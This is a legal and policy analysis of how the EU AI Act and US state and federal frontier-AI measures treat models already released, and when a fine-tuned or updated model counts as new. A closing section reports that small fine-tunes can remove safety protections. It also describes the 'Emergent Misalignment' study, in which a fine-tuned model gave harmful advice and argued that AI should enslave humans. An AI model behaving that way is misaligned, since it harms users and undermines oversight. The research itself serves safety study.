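The Commission's guidance on high-risk systems, described in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), deals with classification. Its three documents cover general principles, Annex I and Annex III, with examples for all eight areas in Annex III. The guidance can help a provider work out whether its system is high-risk, and so whether it needs the exemption. Article 96 separately tasks the Commission with writing guidelines on substantial modification, which would presumably also help in interpreting "significant changes".

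### Objections during the negotiations

The most direct objection came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions. In a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026, they pointed out that postponing the rules would leave more high-risk systems permanently outside them because of Article 111(2), according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*. In 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, they had already objected to exempting existing systems, as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

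The authorities accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective", according to a summary on the Romanian authority's website, dataprotection.ro. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for certain obligations, such as transparency, and to keep other delays as short as possible.

Lawmakers give their reasons for the delay in recital 40. Technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up national authorities, and applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs significantly. These are good reasons to start the rules later, but they don't explain why a system launched during the delay should remain exempt after it ends. By December 2027, a company that launched its product in November should be able to use the new standards about as easily as one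 that launches in January.

Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Systems launched after that date would have had to comply when the rules started, which is roughly how the original text treated regulated products. Recital 39 cites only the general aims of giving providers "sufficient time" and clarifying the rules for existing systems. Providers' need for time to adapt would justify a compliance delay, but it is a weaker argument for an exemption that may never end.

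Parliament and the Council kept the substance of the Commission's version of Article 111(2) and accepted the Commission's one-unit recital unchanged. Both texts appear in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table from May 2026 that shows each side's position next to the draft agreement.

The final regulation did address the authorities' worry about legal certainty by setting fixed dates, though their criticism may or may not have been the reason. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the present dates. Because the exemption depends on the date the rules start to apply, a company launching a product in early 2027 might not have known whether the product would be exempt.

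Others thought the Omnibus gave companies too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", since the EU only gave itself more time. This criticism is fair for companies that will launch or redesign products after the new dates. But a company that launches a product just before those dates and then leaves it unchanged gains much more than a delay, because the product stays exempt.

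### Four months to mark synthetic content

Lawmakers were much stricter about the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated content. Article 111(4) gave systems already on the market only four months to comply, until 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the first day.

This is a compliance delay, so it doesn't raise questions about units or design changes, and a provider can't extend it by leaving the system unchanged. The Commission and the Council wanted six months and Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four. Recital 38 says the delay is meant to let providers adapt "without disrupting the market".

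Differences between the duties might justify some of the contrast. A provider can often mark output after the model has produced it, whereas the high-risk rules also cover earlier decisions about data and system design. But this supports a longer delay for high-risk systems rather than an exemption that lasts until they change. The 2030 deadline for public authorities also suggests that lawmakers thought even old high-risk systems could comply eventually.

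As of December 2026, the AI Act treats existing models and systems as follows:

| Provision | What it covers | Cut-off date | When existing models or systems must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 111(1) | AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Article 111(2), Annex III | Sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | After a significant design change |
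| Article 111(2), Annex I | Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | After a significant design change |
| Article 111(2), public authorities | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for Annex III or Annex I | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Article 111(3) | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
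| Article 111(4) | Marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Article 5 | Prohibited practices | None | As soon as each prohibition applies |

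## How US state laws and bills in Congress treat models already released

California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models have no grandfather clause, but their reporting requirements are prospective. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, so a model that was already out when the law took effect needs no report unless the developer substantially changes it and releases the result. Other duties apply to the company and cover every frontier model it has trained, however old. Illinois follows the same template and adds yearly audits.

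An unchanged model from 2025 may therefore never need a safety report in any of these states, whereas the EU expects documents for older general-purpose models by August 2027. California's separate law on training data, however, covers systems released as far back as January 2022.

### California's reports on new models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so most of the thousands of models released before 2026 are too small for the law to cover.

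The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. Suppose a company released a frontier model called Kestrel in October 2025 and has served it unchanged from its own computers ever since. The company almost certainly owes no report, because Kestrel wasn't new when the law took effect in January 2026 and nobody can publish a report before or during a launch that has already happened. One could argue that the company deploys Kestrel every day, since SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, but that wouldn't make Kestrel a new model.

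SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers, those whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

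Kestrel's developer need not disclose any of this, though it may have published some of it in 2025. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers may also use a model card, the document many of them issue with a launch, in place of the separate report SB 53 requires. Covering older models would probably have meant little extra work for developers that had already written good model cards. The public knows least about the models of developers that had not written good ones.

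Whether a model counts as old under SB 53 depends on when it was deployed, not when it was trained. A company that finished training a model in November 2025 and launched it in January 2026 owed a report. Letting outside experts test the model in December wouldn't have changed that, because the definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Using the model inside the company wouldn't have changed it either. The European Commission, by contrast, thinks some internal use can put a model on the market and so make it a legacy model.

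SB 53 is less clear about models first released outside California. If a company launched a model in Asia in 2025 and first offered it to Californians in 2026, the model probably wouldn't count as new in 2026, because the law's definition of deployment doesn't mention California. But a state prosecutor could argue that a model is new when it first reaches the people the law protects.

An old model can also become a frontier model later, because computing power the developer uses for any fine-tuning or other material modification counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose the original training of a 2025 model took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and further training in 2026 takes another 0.2 × 10²⁶. The updated version, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model and needs a report when the developer releases it, even though the 2025 version was outside the law. If a model is already above the threshold, an update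 needs a report if it is a substantial modification, and SB 53 leaves large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide that.

### California's duties on the company

The company behind Kestrel still has several duties that apply to Kestrel, assuming it is a large developer:

- It must publish and follow a safety framework that applies to its frontier models. SB 53 makes no exception for older ones.
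- It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident involving any of its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it.
- It must send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
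- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, avoid misleading statements and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

The framework's effect on an older model depends mostly on what the company writes in it. The company has to describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and responds to incidents, but much of the required content concerns decisions it has already made about Kestrel. For example, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it secures *unreleased* weights. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the company to test Kestrel again, even if researchers have since found new ways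 to misuse it. A company that promises in its framework to retest every model each year has to do so or risk a fine, so a cautious legal department might prefer not to make that promise.

The duty to report incidents is firmer because it depends on what happens after the law takes effect. It could apply even to weights that a developer posted in 2025. If someone used a downloaded copy in 2027 to make a biological weapon that killed a hundred people, and the model materially contributed, the developer would have to report the harm as a critical safety incident. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. The law also counts unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury as an incident, which makes little sense for weights that anyone may download.

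SB 53's whistleblower rules cover older models that its other provisions do not. They protect safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any "foundation model", a broader category with no compute threshold. For example, they would protect an employee who reported such a risk from a smaller model that the company released in 2023.

A company can also come under these rules years after releasing a model. Suppose Kestrel's developer had revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026. It would become a large developer in 2027 and would then need a framework covering Kestrel, which it launched when it was too small to need one. The definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company can't leave the category by switching to smaller models.

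If California raised the threshold, Kestrel could drop out of the law completely, including the rules on incidents, without becoming any safer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they capture models "at the frontier". As training runs grow, this may well lead to a higher threshold. A lower threshold would bring in older models that nobody expected the law to cover. Lawmakers did foresee a need for more legislation if models behind the frontier became dangerous.

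### New York's registration requirement

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled closely on SB 53. The amended act uses SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its trigger for transparency reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

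New York's later start has a limited effect because California already requires nearly the same report. A frontier model released on 31 December 2026, one day before New York's requirement begins, still needs the California report from launch. Only frontier models released before 2026 need neither.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. "Operating" includes running a model released years ago, so Kestrel's developer needs a statement on file from 1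 January 2027 to keep serving New Yorkers.

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, however, the statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about how safe Kestrel is. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model changes owners, so selling an old model would require a new filing. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

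With open weights, it is harder to tell who operates the model. If a New York hospital downloads Kestrel and runs it on its own servers, the hospital operates it in the ordinary sense. But the filing duty binds only large frontier developers, so the hospital shouldn't have to register. The penalty clause is worded more broadly, covering "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define, but it penalises only the failure to make a filing that the section requires. Kestrel's developer is arguably still deploying the model as long as its download page is up. If the developer took the page down in 2026, it has a good argument that it no longer deploys or operates Kestrel, though it would still have to register if it ran any other frontier model in New York.

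New York could get more information about older models without a new statute. The new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the Act may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A rule requiring a short risk summary for every frontier model still in service would fit the Act's purpose. Developers would probably object that the legislature deliberately limited reports to new and substantially modified models.

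### Illinois and its audits from 2028

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and its annual independent audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. Developers owe a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, as a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, *IL SB0315* (2026), confirms. Kestrel should therefore need no report in Illinois either.

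The company duties again apply regardless of a model's age. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists a public safety framework, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says in its summary that incident reporting and mandatory disclosure statements start on 1 January 2027. Other duties may start later. In *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group expected most operational requirements to begin by 2028.

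Audits could matter for older models, but only indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes them as compliance audits of large developers, the first that any US law has required. The auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations, which include following its own framework. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on what the company has promised, even more for old models than for new ones. If the company promises in its framework to test every model in service each year, the auditor can ask for Kestrel's results. If the framework covers only the decision to launch a model, the auditor may have nothing to check for one that launched in 2025.

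Some developers may have auditors well before 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### California's training-data law reaches back to 2022

California's AB 2013 requires documentation for some generative AI systems that were already released. According to the California Legislature's summary in SB 53, developers had until 1 January 2026 to post documentation about the training data on their websites for systems that were released on or after 1 January 2022 and were publicly available to Californians. Developers must do the same before releasing a new system, or a substantial modification of an old one, after that date.

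The law's duty started in January 2026, but the cut-off between old and new systems is January 2022. The duty therefore applies to a chatbot launched in 2023, while a text generator launched in 2021 is exempt unless its developer substantially modifies it. Like the EU's exemption for high-risk systems, this one lasts until the system is changed, but its cut-off came four years before the duty started, so developers couldn't rush out products to qualify. The exemption also covers very little, because most generative AI products in use today came out after January 2022.

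Covering systems released since 2022 doesn't make the law retroactive in the sense of *Landgraf*, at least for systems still on offer in 2026. This is less certain for a system that the developer withdrew in 2024, because the summary could mean that every system released since 2022 needs documentation, or only those that Californians can still use. The same uncertainty affects open weights that a developer posted in 2023 and later took down, if other people still run copies.

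Documentation suits this approach because the developer can write it without altering the model. The developer may still have trouble finding records from 2022, a problem the European Commission anticipated in its guidelines on legacy models. California nevertheless required developers to describe the training data of older systems nineteen months before the EU's deadline for legacy general-purpose models. That weakens the practical argument for leaving older models out of SB 53's reports. A large developer can summarise the risks of a model it still serves, and in some respects this is easier than working out what was in the training data, because the developer can still test the model.

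### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues compare them in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Their effect on models already in use depends on what the government may block.

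Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover models already released. To cover them, Congress would have to require developers to apply for approval by a certain date or stop offering them. Otherwise, a developer could keep selling a risky model from 2026 while a safer competitor waited for permission to launch. The power to block dangerous models might cover existing ones, but only if it applies to continued service as well as release.

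The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee. Under that version, a federal official could suspend a model's "development or deployment", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, and the Commerce Department would step in only over an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike a power to refuse permission to launch, a power to suspend deployment can apply to a model already in service. If the final text defined deployment as SB 53 does, as making a model available to others, the power would very likely cover Kestrel.

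The July bill also had duties much like those in the state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes safety frameworks, registrations, incident reports and a new Under Secretary of Commerce to receive them. Incident reports would presumably cover older models for the same reason as in California. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for the frameworks, so even new models wouldn't have to meet every requirement immediately.

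Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves and sets a federal floor for AI legislation. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so if a federal act left out older models, states could still apply stricter rules to them.

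The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. These powers apply before deployment, but three others in the draft could affect existing models.

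The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, whereas Hashim and colleagues expect most other measures to take 18 months. An order might stop a training run, and presumably it could also stop a company from serving a dangerous model. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, most of it would start in December 2028. Until then, these orders would be the main federal tool against a model released without government testing. They might remain the main tool afterwards for models released before December 2028, unless Congress also required tests of models already in service.

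The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. A company that uses Kestrel to design its successor might then have to put people back in charge of the work, even though Kestrel is an old model. Like the state laws' duties on internal use, this requirement would depend on how the company uses the model now.

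Finally, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose Kestrel breaks into a stranger's computer in 2029. If the developer still offers Kestrel as a service, holding it liable is fairly easy to defend, because it chose to continue the service after the law changed. If the developer posted the weights in 2025 and did nothing further, it can argue that Congress is attaching new consequences to a finished act. The victim would reply that the harmful act took place in 2029. If the statute does not specify which date counts, the courts' presumption against retroactivity would favour the developer. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether liability depends on the date of the release or the date of the harm.

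With open weights, a halting order could end only the developer's own service and downloads.

California may get a similar emergency power before Congress acts. In November 2026, the state unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, according to Hashim and colleagues' newsletter that month. A shutdown power would be of little use if it exempted models already running.

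| Law or proposal | Start | Event that triggers a duty or decision about a model | Effect on a model already released | Company duties that reach older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | No report unless substantially modified | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No report unless substantially modified | Same as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement to keep operating |
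| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | No report unless substantially modified | Same as New York, plus annual audits |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Making a generative AI system available to Californians | Training-data documentation if released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022 | None needed, since the duty covers older systems directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Officials could probably suspend deployment | Safety framework, registration, incident reports (July version) |
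| MONITOR Act | Not law | Release, which needs approval | Approval alone wouldn't reach it | Depends on the final text |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment, which needs testing | Emergency halting orders could probably reach it | Human oversight, and liability for harm to third parties |

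## When an updated or fine-tuned model counts as new

Developers usually keep changing a model after they release it. They train it on newer data, teach it to use tools and sell smaller versions of it. If they have published the weights, other people alter it too. After enough changes, it is hard to call the result the same model, and the company has a weak claim to the original's grandfathered status.

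The AI Act doesn't define when a changed general-purpose model counts as new. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the answer depends on who makes the change. The original developer can keep building on a legacy model without it ever becoming new. An outsider who does enough further training takes on duties of its own, and most law firms that have written about this think those duties apply immediately.

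### Updates by the original developer

Developers usually train a large model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. Post-training then shapes it through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later develops from that run counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly compress, merge and distil models, which makes it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins.

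The two-year delay covers a legacy model's whole lifecycle (paragraph 109), so a company that released a model in July 2025 could release a much better version under a new name in December 2026 and still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, concludes that the original provider's later work never results in a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* says more cautiously that the guidelines support an argument that the delay continues, unless the provider carries out a new large pre-training run, which results in a new model.

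That exception may be hard to apply. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the "foundational" run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. If a developer trained its 2025 weights further, on as much general text as it used the first time, it would call this further development of the old model because it didn't start from scratch. The AI Office could answer that the run meets the definition because it was large and general and built new capabilities. The guidelines set no amount of data or computing power at which continued training becomes a second foundational run.

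The lifecycle rule makes much more sense for models released after the cut-off. Their providers have duties for the model's whole lifecycle, and an update counts as part of the same model, so a provider can't escape those duties by giving the update a new name. The provider of a legacy model has no such duties yet, so under the same rule, updates to that model get the same delay.

The Commission could have avoided this by keeping a rule from earlier working documents. According to Clifford Chance, those documents treated an update as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original training compute, even if the original provider made it. The final guidelines apply that limit only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model.

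### The one-third threshold for outsiders

A downstream modifier is someone who alters a model without being its original provider or acting on the provider's behalf. The recitals of the AI Act recognise that people may fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when doing so makes them providers. The Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

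CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, treats a significant change to the model as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. A modifier could therefore count as a provider even below the threshold, or exceed it and still argue that the model had barely changed.

The Commission says it chose this amount of compute because it expects so much training to change the model noticeably and to involve a lot of new data, which copyright holders may want to know about. It also thinks the provider of an original model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk. It made the threshold relative because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones.

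An outsider may not know how much compute the original developer used. If it can't find out or make an estimate, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its general thresholds:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't

The substitute threshold can be far stricter than the real one. If a systemic-risk model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a modifier who knows that figure can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original compute. A modifier who doesn't know it can use only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer helps downstream modifiers by publishing its training compute.

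A modifier who becomes a provider can limit its technical documentation to the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary to the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. For a systemic-risk model, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties on risk. The risk duties are harder to confine to the modification, because a tester can only examine the altered model as a whole.

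The guidelines are less definite about fine-tuning through an API, where a customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. The Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If a retailer customises a hosted legacy model this way, the original provider could therefore legally count as the one who made the change. The delay would then continue regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

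Most outsiders who fine-tune models will never become model providers. They may still have duties as providers of AI systems, where a separate test of significant design change applies. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study of modifications, notes that someone who turns a system into a high-risk one may become its new provider. A company that lightly fine-tunes a legacy model and sells it as a recruitment tool would have nothing to document as a model provider, but might have to meet the high-risk rules for the tool.

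### The same training by different companies

Suppose a developer put a model called Plover on the EU market in March 2025 and published the weights. Plover has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard estimate for this kind of model is six operations per parameter per token, so the training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Plover is a legacy model without systemic risk. The threshold for an outsider who modifies it is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training, or about 3.3 trillion more tokens.

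In January 2027, a legal publisher fine-tunes Plover on 8 billion tokens of contracts and court rulings and puts the result on sale. The fine-tuning takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original training. The publisher doesn't become a model provider, so it has no duties for the model now or in August 2027.

A larger company trains Plover on 5 trillion more tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is half the original compute and well above the threshold, so the company becomes a provider. On the stricter reading, it must have its documentation, copyright policy and data summary ready by the day of release. If it publishes its version under a qualifying open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and data summary.

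Suppose Plover's own developer does the same training on the same data. The weights could be identical, but under the lifecycle rule the model still counts as the March 2025 Plover, so the developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

If the developer instead adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the Act presumes that Plover has systemic risk. Normally a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. But Article 111(3) postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and makes no exception for notification or risk assessment. Read literally, it lets Plover's developer wait until August to do either. The guidelines don't discuss a legacy model that crosses the threshold during the delay. A sensible developer would notify anyway, since it could be fined if the literal reading is wrong.

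An outsider who added the same amount of compute would be in a much worse position. When someone builds on existing weights, the Commission counts the compute that produced those weights towards the systemic-risk total. The outsider's model would therefore also come to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the outsider would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties, probably from the first day.

| Change to Plover in January 2027 | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Duties for the altered model |
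|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's fine-tune | 5 × 10²¹ | About 6 × 10²⁴ | None as a model provider |
| Outsider's further training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | Immediate on the stricter reading, limited to the modification |
| Developer's further training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | From 2 August 2027 |
| Outsider's further training | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Immediate on the stricter reading, including systemic-risk duties |
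| Developer's further training | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Literally from 2 August 2027, including systemic-risk duties |

Real records are less precise than these figures. The Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30% margin of error, so an outsider that estimates 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have crossed Plover's threshold without knowing it. If the outsider couldn't estimate Plover's original compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, sixty times lower. The guidelines also don't specify whether to add together the compute from separate modifications. An outsider that releases four updates, each using a fifth of the original compute, stays below the one-third threshold each time but uses 80% of the original compute in total.

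### Whether late derivatives share the delay

Two and a half weeks before the Commission published its guidelines, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) proposed a simpler rule. The law firm argued that if the original model was on the market before the cut-off, every derivative should have until August 2027, no matter who made it or how much they changed the original.

The Commission did not adopt that rule. In *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), the law firm Mishcon de Reya interprets the final guidelines as ending the delay for an outsider's modification above the threshold, and DLA Piper, another law firm, agrees. Clifford Chance thinks this seems to follow but expects difficulties in practice. It also notes that the guidelines appear to avoid expressly calling the modified model new.

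The text of the Act favours the stricter reading. Article 111(3) gives more time to providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The larger company's version of Plover didn't exist then, and the company wasn't the provider of any model that did. The recital about fine-tuning also refers to "new models". But Simmons & Simmons made five arguments that don't depend on the wording.

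The firm argued, on grounds of legal certainty, that regulating a small tweak to a model that was itself still exempt would be farcical, and that drawing a line between small and large changes would be arbitrary. The guidelines answer the first complaint, because the legal publisher in the example has no model duties at all. They only partly answer the second. A third of the original compute is a clear threshold, but the actual test is whether the change is significant, so a modifier below the threshold can't be entirely sure that its change doesn't count.

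Simmons & Simmons also argued that nobody can write meaningful documentation for a change to an undocumented model. The argument has some merit, because the Act expects a modifier to add to the existing technical documentation, and a legacy model may have none until August 2027. The company that extends Plover may be unable to explain how its changes affect an architecture that the developer never properly described. But it knows what data it added and where it got it, so it can write a data summary and a copyright policy without help. The missing documents would justify less detailed technical documentation, but not exempting the derivative from every obligation.

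The argument about burdens on small companies depends on the size of the original model. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching Plover's threshold would cost nearly $3 million in computing alone. A company that can spend that much can presumably afford to describe its training data. For an original model that took only 10²³ FLOP to train, reaching the threshold would cost about $46,000, well within a start-up's budget. Small companies working on small models could thus become providers, although their duties would be limited to paperwork about their own changes.

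The firm's fourth argument was that immediate duties would discourage modifying models and building new products. This was more persuasive in July 2025, when the guidelines had not been published and the rules were a month from taking effect. A company that starts a modification now can choose a newer base model whose provider must already give documentation to companies that build on it. A delay for every derivative would also have made undocumented models more attractive to build on than documented ones until August 2027.

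Finally, Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue the modifier of a legacy model while its original developer remained protected. This unequal treatment, which follows from the stricter reading, isn't obviously unfair, because the developer trained its model before the rules applied, whereas the modifier chose its data and release date knowing what the law required. The better treatment of the developer's own updates is harder to justify, because the developer also knows the rules when it trains Plover again in 2027 and still gets the delay.

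The stricter reading seems right for outsiders. If anything needs changing, it is the generous treatment of original developers. Its best justification is the convenience of having a single definition of "model". The Commission may see little point in changing it because the deadline is only eight months away.

### Changes that compute doesn't measure

Training compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, though it is easy to count. In 2025, the update to the international safety report found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo protections that researchers built into the weights. If each example were 500 tokens long and the user trained on the full set ten times, fine-tuning Plover this way would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the one-third threshold is almost seven million times higher.

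DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The firm gives no measurements, but other evidence points the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. In about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it did things like give harmful advice or argue that AI should enslave humans.

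That experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI kept control of the weights. Under the Commission's approach, one could argue that OpenAI made the modification and that the altered model was a later stage of GPT-4o. If someone fine-tuned an open-weight model in the same way, they would be a downstream modifier, but the change would fall far below the threshold. In neither case would the guidelines treat the result as a new model, although most people would consider the change important.

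The Commission can reasonably argue that removing safeguards takes little compute and is well known, so the provider of a systemic-risk model can foresee it and should cover it in its own risk assessment. The provider can't foresee large modifications, which is why the duty for those moves to the modifier. This division works only when the original provider has to assess risks. Providers of legacy models don't have to until August 2027, and providers of models without systemic risk never do. The AI Office could also rely on the underlying test and argue that stripping the safeguards from a systemic-risk model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. Whoever did it would then have to submit a notification, assess the risks and meet all the other duties. The Office may not want to pursue hobbyists for this, but the guidelines would allow it to.

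Reinforcement learning causes a different problem for the lifecycle rule, which treats pre-training as creating the model and everything afterwards as refining it. That was a fair description when post-training used a small share of the compute. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained its Grok 4 model with reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. A developer that did this to a legacy model in 2026 would roughly double its training compute and might greatly improve its reasoning, but under the guidelines it would still count as the same model and keep its original deadline.

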